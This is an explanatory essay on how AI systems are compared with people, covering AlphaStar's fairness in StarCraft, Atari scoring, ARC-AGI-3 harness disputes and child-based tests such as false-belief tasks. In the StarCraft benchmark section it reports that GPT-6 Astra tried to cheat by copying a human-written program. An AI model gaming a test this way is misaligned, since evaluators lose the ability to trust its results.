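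The reply explains why human peaks come outside combat, and it is right that the actions can't be separated from the thinking behind them. It is less convincing about precision. MaNa's flicking between two hotkeys is much easier than clicking on a succession of small moving targets, so it doesn't show that he could have carried out AlphaStar's battle commands even if someone had told him what they were. Korzekwa and the former player also disagree about what counts as skill, which no recording can settle. Korzekwa wants to know whether machines make better decisions than people, and discounts speed. The former player thinks being good at StarCraft means choosing well at speed.

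The later ladder games had a tighter limit, which DeepMind set after consulting TLO. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) explains that one of the 22 permitted actions could count as up to three in the game's own APM counter. The limit therefore works out at 264 actions a minute by DeepMind's count and up to 792 by the game's. Moving the camera used up an action as well. The choice of count again decides who looks faster:

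| Race | Average APM: AlphaStar | Average APM: people | Average effective APM: AlphaStar | Average effective APM: people | Effective APM, 99.9th percentile: AlphaStar | Effective APM, 99.9th percentile: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

Humans averaged more raw actions per minute than AlphaStar, but slightly fewer effective ones. The much higher peaks recorded for humans are suspect, because the highest effective figure for a human Zerg player was 4,166 actions per minute, or 69 per second, which is possible only by holding down a key. Korzekwa looked at recordings that players believed to be of AlphaStar on the ladder and found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, none of them in combat.

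An experiment by Vinyals and colleagues gives the former player some support, since letting the agents act faster did not make them stronger. The team trained agents under different action limits and rated them against a fixed set of other agents. Halving the limit barely changed the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing it lowered the rating to 1,392, possibly because the agent then spent its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning more strategies. However, the experiment used one map, one race and a shorter training run, and every agent had the same perfect aim, so it cannot show how much precision helped against people.

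TLO wrote that the ladder version had "excellent and precise control" but did not feel superhuman. He is a good judge but not a disinterested one, since he advised the team and co-authored the paper. Korzekwa's conclusion does not depend on the speed question and applies to any comparison of this kind. Either machines can plan far ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or StarCraft requires less of those abilities than everyone had assumed, and we can't tell which from the results alone.

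### Seven kinds of fairness

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) sorts such complaints into seven dimensions on which a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair.

- Input: whether both perceive the game in the same way, for instance as pixels on a screen.
- Output: whether both have the same actions available, with the same speed and precision.
- Experience: how long each has played this game and similar ones.
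- Knowledge: what each can draw on that others have compiled, such as a book of chess openings.
- Compute: how much processing power each has. One could count energy, neurons, positions examined or money, and none of these gives an obviously right comparison with a brain.
- Psychological: whether both are subject to fear, joy and fatigue.
- Common sense: what each knows from outside the game, such as that dragons are usually dangerous and coins worth picking up.

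Earlier game-playing systems had drawn similar complaints. After losing to Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, Kasparov objected that he had not been able to study its earlier games, while IBM had prepared openings especially for him (though none of them came up). He also mentioned fear and the need to rest. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, could read the health and strength of every unit in sight at once, whereas a person has to click on each one. It beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of its competitive games over four days of open play, yet one human team beat it ten times in a row. Unlike AlphaStar's ladder opponents, these players knew what they were playing and could try again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

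Canaan and colleagues published before the ladder results and did not score AlphaStar themselves. On the evidence above, a scoring might look like this:

| Dimension | December 2018 | January 2019 | Ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Machine well ahead: saw all visible units at once | Machine slightly ahead: one screen, but exact data in place of pixels | Machine slightly ahead, for the same reason |
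| Output | Machine well ahead: precise bursts of about 500 APM in battle | Machine ahead: still precise, but had to control a camera | Close: tighter limit, still precise |
| Experience | Machine far ahead: up to 200 years of play | Machine far ahead, with half the training of the agents that beat MaNa | Machine far ahead: 44 days in the league |
| Knowledge | Machine ahead: learned from human games, while its opponents had never seen it play | Closer: MaNa had played five related agents | Machine ahead: 971,000 human games, and opponents unaware of what they faced |
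| Compute | No agreed measure: 16 specialised chips per agent in training, one desktop graphics card in play | No agreed measure | No agreed measure: 32 chips per agent in training, one graphics card in play |
| Psychological | Machine ahead: no nerves or tiredness | Machine ahead: MaNa was playing live | Machine slightly ahead: for most opponents it was an ordinary game |
| Common sense | People ahead | People ahead, as the transport raids showed | People ahead |

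DeepMind made the contest much fairer in input and output but left the other dimensions of fairness mostly unchanged. AlphaStar did less well as input and output became fairer, which fits the suspicion that its advantages there had accounted for part of its winning margin in December. This is only a suspicion, because the races, maps and opponents changed at the same time.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair competition is possible only with a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They argue this partly on the grounds that giving the person matching aids has no clear stopping point. If a chess program may consult stored openings, perhaps a person should be allowed a book, and then spare boards to try out moves on. Eventually the person would have a chess program too, and both sides would play the moves generated by the same program. Forbidding the machine's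 unfair techniques instead would leave it with nothing, because everything a program does is calculation of some kind.

If fairness means equality on all seven dimensions, the conclusion follows almost automatically, because the dimensions cover nearly every way a machine differs from a person. But by that standard people cannot compete fairly with one another either. Canaan and colleagues note that organisers of human contests usually regulate only input and output, with weight classes or bans on drugs, and treat other differences as part of a player's skill. For example, people don't consider a chess match unfair because one player has studied twenty years longer.

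How fair a match must be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Someone who claims that AlphaStar wins more ladder games than 99.8% of players under DeepMind's conditions only has to state those conditions. The claim that it makes better decisions than they do requires similar input and output, which the ladder games came close to providing. The claim that it learns as well as people do requires similar experience, and that comparison can't be made fair because no human player has had 200 years to practise. Only the largest claim, that winning shows human-level intelligence, justifies demanding a near-human machine. Canaan and colleagues are right to reject that claim, but their better reason is that success in any single game doesn't show what a system could do elsewhere. Even within StarCraft, AlphaStar used a separate neural network for each of the three races.

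### StarCraft since AlphaStar

These results are seven years old. *Adaptive Command* (2025) lists successors including TStarBot-X and SCC, which did well against players in the two highest leagues, and ROA-Star, which did well against professionals. More recent work uses language models, which play under very different conditions.

Several of these projects use StarCraft II's built-in opponents, which come in ten levels. According to *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), most of the language models in a 2024 study beat level 5, "Harder". DeepMind rated level 7, "Elite", about equal to a human player in the gold league, the third lowest of seven leagues. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) still mainly uses levels 5 and 6, but the newest model it tests is GPT-4o, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

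The models often play a reduced game as well. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) compares the available test environments and finds that the one from the 2024 study lacks detailed control of units, coverage of all three races and matches between agents, all of which its own environment has. In *Orak* (2025), a collection of tests based on video games, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four of their StarCraft II matches against a built-in opponent, but the researchers paused the game whenever a model was thinking. Critics of AlphaStar complained that it acted too fast for a person to keep up. Pausing gives these models a different advantage, unlimited time to think, in a game that is hard for people largely because of time pressure.

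A newer test, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), avoids the problem by taking the language model out of the match. Each model has one hour to write a program that plays the original game, StarCraft: Brood War, and can run practice games and read summaries of them. The finished program then plays against programs written by other models and by people, always Protoss against Protoss on three maps. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first among the models, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written ones.

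That 7% compares the models with human programmers, not human players. The top program, Stardust, has been among the strongest for years, whereas the models had an hour, so the advantage in experience has moved to the human side. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 Astra took a shortcut by copying a program that a person had written. *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, identifies the program as Stardust and adds that McPheeters removed the copied code. A few hours later, he said that Astra's own program could beat opponents in the top category. He gave no win rate, but his remark suggests that the result depends heavily on the one-hour limit.

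## Why winning a game does not establish general ability

When a new colleague drafts a good contract, we assume they can also read a timetable and remember yesterday's conversation. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argues that the same habit misleads people about machines. He distinguishes performance, what a system did on a particular task, from competence, the wider ability that an observer infers from it. He says that we "use cues from how a person performs any particular task" to estimate how they would do at another (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In a later restatement, he adds that when people do this with an AI system, their estimate is usually far too high.

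Winning a difficult game is evidence of general ability in a person because human skills are correlated. Someone who can do a difficult thing can nearly always do the easier things related to it, and people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on very different ones. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in a machine built for only one skill, such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could not play draughts.

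Even within one game, a strong performance can mislead. Canaan and colleagues cite AI researcher Mike Cook's warning that OpenAI's Dota 2 system might look better overall than it was because it excelled at a few parts of the game, such as team fights. They also cite Gary Marcus's criticism that DeepMind's Go programs could not adapt to variations of the game without further training. A strong human player can still play on a slightly larger board, though less well at first.

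### Atari and the games tester

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. A point in one game is worth nothing in another, so they converted each result into a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the score of the person chosen for comparison. A program no better than random gets 0%, and one that equals the person gets 100%.

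Suppose a program scores 500%, 90% and 10% on three games, where 100% is human level. Its mean is 200% and its median is 90%, so it could be called twice as good as a human or slightly worse. Both descriptions omit that it beat the human at only one game and could barely play another. The mean is also very sensitive to a single lopsided game. If the 500% became 5,000%, the mean would rise to 1,700% while the median stayed at 90%.

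The human in the original work was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of at most five minutes each. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% of the tester's score as comparable to human performance, and DQN reached that mark on 29 of the 49 games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gives DQN a score of 1,327% under the formula.

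Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, used human world records instead of the tester's scores. The record for Breakout is 864 points, which would reduce DQN's score from 1,327% to 46%. They concluded that earlier claims of superhuman play on Atari might not be accurate, since even the best programs of 2019 were far from the records on most games. A world record is a severe standard, because its holder may have practised for years, but a tester with two hours' practice sets a lenient one for a program that had about 38 days of play on each game.

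The formula measures only how well DQN played the game it had trained on. In *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, George (2017) reports that he and his colleagues tried small changes to the look of Breakout. He says that even a change of brightness, which would not affect a person's play, made the "human-level" player dramatically worse. George gives no figures, and his company, Vicarious AI, was pursuing a rival approach, so it is hard to know how large the effect was. But a drop is plausible, because DQN learned from the pixels on the screen and had seen the game at only one brightness in training.

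DeepMind could probably have fixed this by varying the brightness during training, but the next unfamiliar change would have required more training again. George compares such successes to a catapult built by a flight researcher who set out to get objects through the air. The catapult is extremely useful, but it isn't a bird. He would allow the term "human-level" only for tests that require learning from few examples, coping with data unlike the training data, and handling new tasks.

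### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the general version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, he argued, either with enough training data or by building in enough of their own knowledge. A high score may therefore reflect the developers' resources and intelligence more than the machine's. He proposed to measure intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. His full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training. Without the averaging and weights, the credit for one task is roughly:

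skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations differ a good deal from those in training. Suppose two programs reach the same skill on the same test, and both start with 2 units of prior knowledge, but one needs 8 units of experience and the other 998. The denominators, prior knowledge plus experience, are 10 and 1,000, so the first program gets a hundred times as much credit, although a leaderboard would show them as equal.

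The formula is difficult to apply to people. The games tester needed two hours of Breakout, compared with DQN's 38 days, but also had a lifetime of experience with bouncing balls. That experience belongs in the denominator too, and nobody knows how to measure it. Chollet also defined several of his quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a certain job, and no procedure can calculate that length in general. His formula is therefore more useful as advice on designing tests than as a calculation.

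In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including IQ scores, the pursuit of rewards and learning efficiency, and prefers one based on the ability to predict. Someone who only wants a job done may not care how the machine learned to do it. Learning efficiency matters more to someone who wants to know how it will handle jobs it wasn't trained to do, and people who call a machine "human-level" usually want to imply something about such jobs.

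### From puzzles to unfamiliar games

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and can be inside one another. No two puzzles share a rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

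This worked for about five years. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and ordinary language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, to run these tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that developers may since have found a way to produce this skill through training as well. A model can generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check its answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, on purpose or by accident. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the correct ARC code numbers, though nobody had told it what the numbers stood for. This shows that Gemini knew the puzzles' format, but it doesn't show how much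 of its score came from practice.

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. The games have no instructions, words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to work out even the aim. The first level is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, and it made the private ones harder and deliberately different.

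The scoring follows Chollet's idea by counting actions. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the machine took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, later levels count for more, and extra credit for beating the baseline is capped. A machine could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest, so the score is not the percentage of games it solved.

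ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the line "Humans score 100%." According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game on first sight, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished it, though many games had six or more finishers. The baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it. If four of the ten did, the third most efficient of the four sets it. So "100%" means that some untrained people can solve each game, which is a much weaker claim than that a typical person can solve them all.

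OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the published games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the scoring rules would keep the average below 100% anyway, because people who gave up get nothing for the levels they never reached and many who finished took more actions than the baseline.

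### Which harness gives the fair comparison

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

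A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the test, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built while studying three of the published games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation took this to mean that the harness contained its designers' strategies, which helped only in games they happened to fit. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation also built a "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists as scoring 95.3% on the published games and describes as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness."

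The official scores therefore came from a minimal set-up that was the same for every model. In July 2026, OpenAI objected that this set-up was a handicap. After every action, the set-up discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn, without its earlier plans. OpenAI reran the published games with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material before it is lost. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

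By September ARC Prize was reporting both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on 55 of the private games for a Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
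| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning switched off than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. This suggests the lower scores came largely from trouble keeping track of a long game rather than an inability to work out the rules.

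The Standard harness is the better choice for comparing one model with another. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

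The case for the adapter is stronger when the comparison is between a model and a person. The human testers could remember their earlier thinking, so making the model forget its plans after every move would be a poor way to compare how fast they learn. The worry about the Duke harness was that it contained human strategies for these games, whereas the adapter, as far as ARC Prize describes it, contains only a general way of remembering. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call. These claims are compatible if Live Science means that rival companies can't use the adapter to run their own models.

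ARC Prize reasonably counters that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. A capable person with severe amnesia might manage that with a good notebook. But deciding what to write down is an additional skill, and the foundation never tested people on it.

### What the result leaves out

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. It accepts that by its own measure Astra has passed human parity.

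The measure counts only part of what Chollet put in his denominator. It uses actions in the game to represent experience, but leaves out training and anything the model does between actions, including long reasoning and discarded plans. The foundation tried to make training irrelevant by inventing games unlike any others, and the games in the September test were private, which counts strongly in Astra's favour. Even so, the action count would not show whether OpenAI had trained Astra on many invented games in a similar style. The same problem had already affected the earlier puzzles, although there is no evidence that it explains Astra's score.

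Comparing cost instead of moves would also reverse the result. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize puts the fee for its human testers at roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. People cost much less but needed more moves. Neither moves nor cost is the true measure of efficiency, and falling prices could quickly change the cost comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the test that a top score would not be proof of AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It built the test to measure the distance to that goal, but the test covers only one family of skills. Its games follow fixed rules and have a definite end,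 unlike much of the work people do. A machine that fails the test therefore does not meet the definition, but one that passes might still fail at other skills. It would have been more helpful if the foundation had also said in advance what further evidence would be enough, and it is still working out what its next tests should measure.

### The argument from breadth

The opposing view is that success on enough different tasks is evidence of generality. Brooks's warning is most convincing for a machine with one skill. If a single model writes software, drafts legal arguments, proves theorems and learns unfamiliar games, it is harder to dismiss each success as mere performance. We credit people with general ability because they manage so many tasks, even though nobody has tested a person on every possible one.

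If a machine passes every one of *n* tasks drawn at random from a large collection, one can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 3/*n* of the whole collection. After 300 passes with no failures, the limit is about 1%. This calculation requires no theory of intelligence and holds regardless of how the machine acquired its skills.

OpenAI's complaint about the harness is a good example of the argument working. Its researchers doubted Sol's low score because the model had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* and, they say, solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. They inferred that Sol should be able to play simple puzzle games, looked for a fault in the set-up and found one. An observer who refused to infer anything from Sol's other performances would have missed it. The researchers were only partly right, though, since 38.3% was still below their own estimate for the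 average tester.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that tasks are drawn at random, but developers choose which results to announce, and good benchmarks use tasks whose answers are easy to check. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models do best in just those areas, where they have plenty of background knowledge and training can supply an exact signal of right and wrong. A long list of successes might therefore come mostly from tasks that suit the models, and the rule would then apply only to tasks of that kind. Astra's own record is uneven. The Next Web reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found it better than its predecessor at long projects but worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

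The kind of breadth also matters. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of DQN's 49 games, so the learning method was general but no single trained player was. Canaan and colleagues mention a stricter design, the General Video Game AI Competition, in which programs play arcade-style games they have never seen. Results on ten unfamiliar games can be better evidence of how a program would do on an eleventh than results on 49 games it has practised. Astra's results are better evidence of generality than DQN's because one model played all the games and the games were private. They support a confident prediction that Astra would cope with another small game of the same type, and a more cautious prediction about unfamiliar work that lasts for months and has no defined end.

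## Comparing machines with children of a given age

People who doubt that winning a game shows general ability may prefer to compare machines with children, whose abilities are broad and mostly untrained. Three-year-olds are bad at serious games, but they can find their shoes, follow a story and notice when somebody is cross.

People can compare a machine with a child by ability, as in "this program is as clever as a four-year-old", or by how it learns, starting with little and gaining the rest from experience and teaching, as Turing suggested in 1950. A machine could meet either standard without the other. It might answer questions as well as a four-year-old, but only after training on more text than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes. Or it might learn as quickly as a baby, and so after a month know no more than a month-old baby does.

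### Mental age

"As clever as a four-year-old" is a claim about mental age, an idea from the French psychologist Alfred Binet. In 1905 he and Théodore Simon published a series of short tasks to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. Three years later they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child who managed the tasks for six-year-olds but not those for seven-year-olds had a mental age of six, whatever their actual age. Dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100 gave the original IQ. Modern tests instead compare a child with others of the same age and set the average score at 100.

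Tests of this kind save time with two shortcuts. The examiner finds a level at which the child passes every task, then gives credit for all the easier tasks without giving them. The examiner also stops once the child keeps failing, assuming the child would do no better on harder tasks. Both shortcuts depend on abilities appearing in roughly the same order in every test-taker. This is a reasonable assumption for children, who rarely learn fractions before learning to count, but not for machines, which can learn fractions first.

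In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave the verbal part of a standard IQ test for young children to ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts contributed by web users. They wrote a few hundred lines of code to turn the questions into a form ConceptNet could process. An IQ score requires an age, which a database does not have, so they tried several. ConceptNet's IQ was 100 if they treated it as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old.

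Ohlsson and colleagues warned against concluding that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, mainly because its scores were uneven. On a scale where the average four-year-old gets 10 and the standard deviation is 3, ConceptNet scored 13 for defining words and for saying what two things have in common, 10 for general information, and 7 for solving riddles and for explaining everyday customs. The overall verbal score combines three of these five subtests, so ConceptNet was at the 21st, 50th or 79th percentile for four-year-olds, depending on which three the researchers used.

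ConceptNet's mistakes were also unlike a child's. The researchers could not publish the real questions, so they made up similar ones. One riddle described an animal that has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's first answer was "dog" and its second was "farm".

Later researchers have checked more directly whether machines and children find the same things difficult. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compared 22 models that can process both pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The children's scores come from a family of statistical models. In the simplest, the chance of a correct answer is

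e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where θ is the child's ability and δ is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Each question has a single difficulty that applies to everybody. If fractions are harder than addition, no value of θ can describe a test-taker who is better at fractions.

Compared with the children, some of the models were relatively weak at addition and strong at fractions. The children did better at mentally rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while the reverse was true of the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the item-by-item comparison correctly, but on mental rotation, where each question had only two options, all 22 models scored close to chance.

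Tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for the models too, especially for the larger ones. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made errors resembling those of less able children, who were often younger. A mental age might therefore describe a small model's performance on one of these tasks tolerably well, but a single age doesn't work for arithmetic and mental rotation combined.

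### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's four goals

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us although they are extremely complicated. In his view, abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it, and it feels difficult even when the steps are simple.

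This explains well why people misjudge difficulty, but it is less reliable at predicting what machines will do next. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet computers became good at it years before they could write a decent essay.

Rodney Brooks turned the same observation into a research programme. CNET News' *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007) reports four goals he had set for robots:

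- recognising objects as well as a two-year-old does
- understanding language like a child of four
- using their hands as skilfully as a six-year-old
- understanding other people as well as children do at eight

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks explains what each ability expected of a child at a given age involves. He wants people who have spent a long time with both the machine and children of that age to judge whether the machine is as competent, instead of turning the abilities into tests. This makes it harder for developers to train a machine just to pass a test, but if two judges disagree, there is no obvious way to settle it.

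According to Brooks, a two-year-old can recognise a chair unlike any they have seen and judge whether a rock would do as a seat. After seeing one drawing or toy of a giraffe, the child will recognise giraffes in any form. Models in 2026 can name a key or an oddly shaped chair in a photograph, but they learned to do so from vast numbers of pictures. They have more trouble with tasks that depend on looking closely.

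*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) presents 388 picture puzzles that require little language, such as following one line through a tangle, finding two identical figures or counting the blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. The researchers also gave a 20-question version to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Only Gemini consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures.

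The headline figures make the comparison with children look more precise than it is. On a 20-question test, 20 percentage points is four questions, and all the children came from one school. The paper's claim that three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly" also seems too strong, since the adults scored only 80% on finding identical figures and 78% on unfolding cubes. The evidence for a gap between the models and the adults is much stronger.

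Some newer models have similar trouble. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 problems that require looking repeatedly, such as counting the separate connected regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while three people averaged 96.1%. *Technical Performance*, a review by Stanford's AI institute, reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Many children learn to read a clock at around seven.

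**Language.** Today's models write and interpret far more complicated sentences than any four-year-old, and some pass for people in short typed conversations. But most four-year-olds can't read, and Brooks's description is nearly all about speech. The child knows when it is their turn to talk and whom a remark is meant for, follows one voice in a noisy room, understands unfamiliar accents, and can tell when someone they know sounds different from usual. Typed conversation requires almost none of these skills. Brooks was comparing children with the Amazon Echo and Google Home, and voice systems have improved a great deal since, but a model's skill with text doesn't show how well a voice system would follow the conversation at a crowded dinner table.

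Brooks's goal for dexterity is that of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks, fold clothes and safely pick up a cat, even in unfamiliar places. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, an advance on robots that worked only in familiar rooms. The same year, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots cannot learn to use their hands mainly from video, because video leaves out touch. Few people would say that a robot had a six-year-old's dexterity because it could fold a towel, and this is probably the goal that machines are still furthest from reaching.

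An eight-year-old can explain how their beliefs differ from somebody else's, and can often guess what a person wants from their actions. Much of the research on social understanding in machines has concentrated on one part of this ability, understanding that somebody can be mistaken.

### The argument over false beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to keep track of other people's thoughts a theory of mind. The standard test for it is the false-belief task. In Brooks's version, a person sees a toy elephant in box A and leaves the room. While a child watches, the experimenter moves the elephant to box B, then asks the child where the person will look for it. A child who understands false beliefs says box A. Most children can do this by about age five.

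In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, which he compared with the performance of nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded by changing the stories slightly. In one original story, someone finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what the person thinks is inside. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Ullman made the bag transparent so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often answered as though the person still believed the label.

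Kosinski published a stricter version of his test in 2024. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character knew the truth, and reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a task only if it handled all eight correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, a result Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds. The GPT-3.5 model that had seemed to match nine-year-olds on the earlier test solved 20%.

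The new scoring rule removed much of the benefit of guessing. If every scenario had two equally likely answers, a guesser would get all eight right about once in 256 tries. The rule also partly answered Ullman's objection, because a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would fail the stories in which the character knew the truth. But it made the comparison with children less exact. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) explains that the children's results came from past studies. Those children did not have to meet Kosinski's eight-scenario rule, so GPT-4's 75% is not equivalent to 75% for a group of six-year-olds and may well have been harder to achieve.

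Other results are mixed. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), as described in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation*, compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten. Models trained to follow instructions could outperform the children, including on tasks about what one person thinks another person believes. Another study found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level in recognising indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. But Romero and colleagues cite later research in which the ability proved brittle, apparently because the models relied on shallow rules of thumb.

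Ullman argues against crediting a model with a theory of mind for passing the familiar version of a story if it fails when a trivial detail changes. This is persuasive about GPT-3.5, whose training data probably included many false-belief stories but few with a transparent bag. It would be more persuasive with children's answers to the altered stories, since some six-year-olds might also overlook the transparent bag. The results are from 2023, so they are poor evidence about current models.

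Even a model that passed every altered version would have shown only part of what Brooks had in mind. He also expects an eight-year-old to notice when a stranger is looking for something and point it out. False-belief tasks don't test this kind of noticing, because somebody else has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in a short story. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most research on machines' theory of mind has used these tasks.

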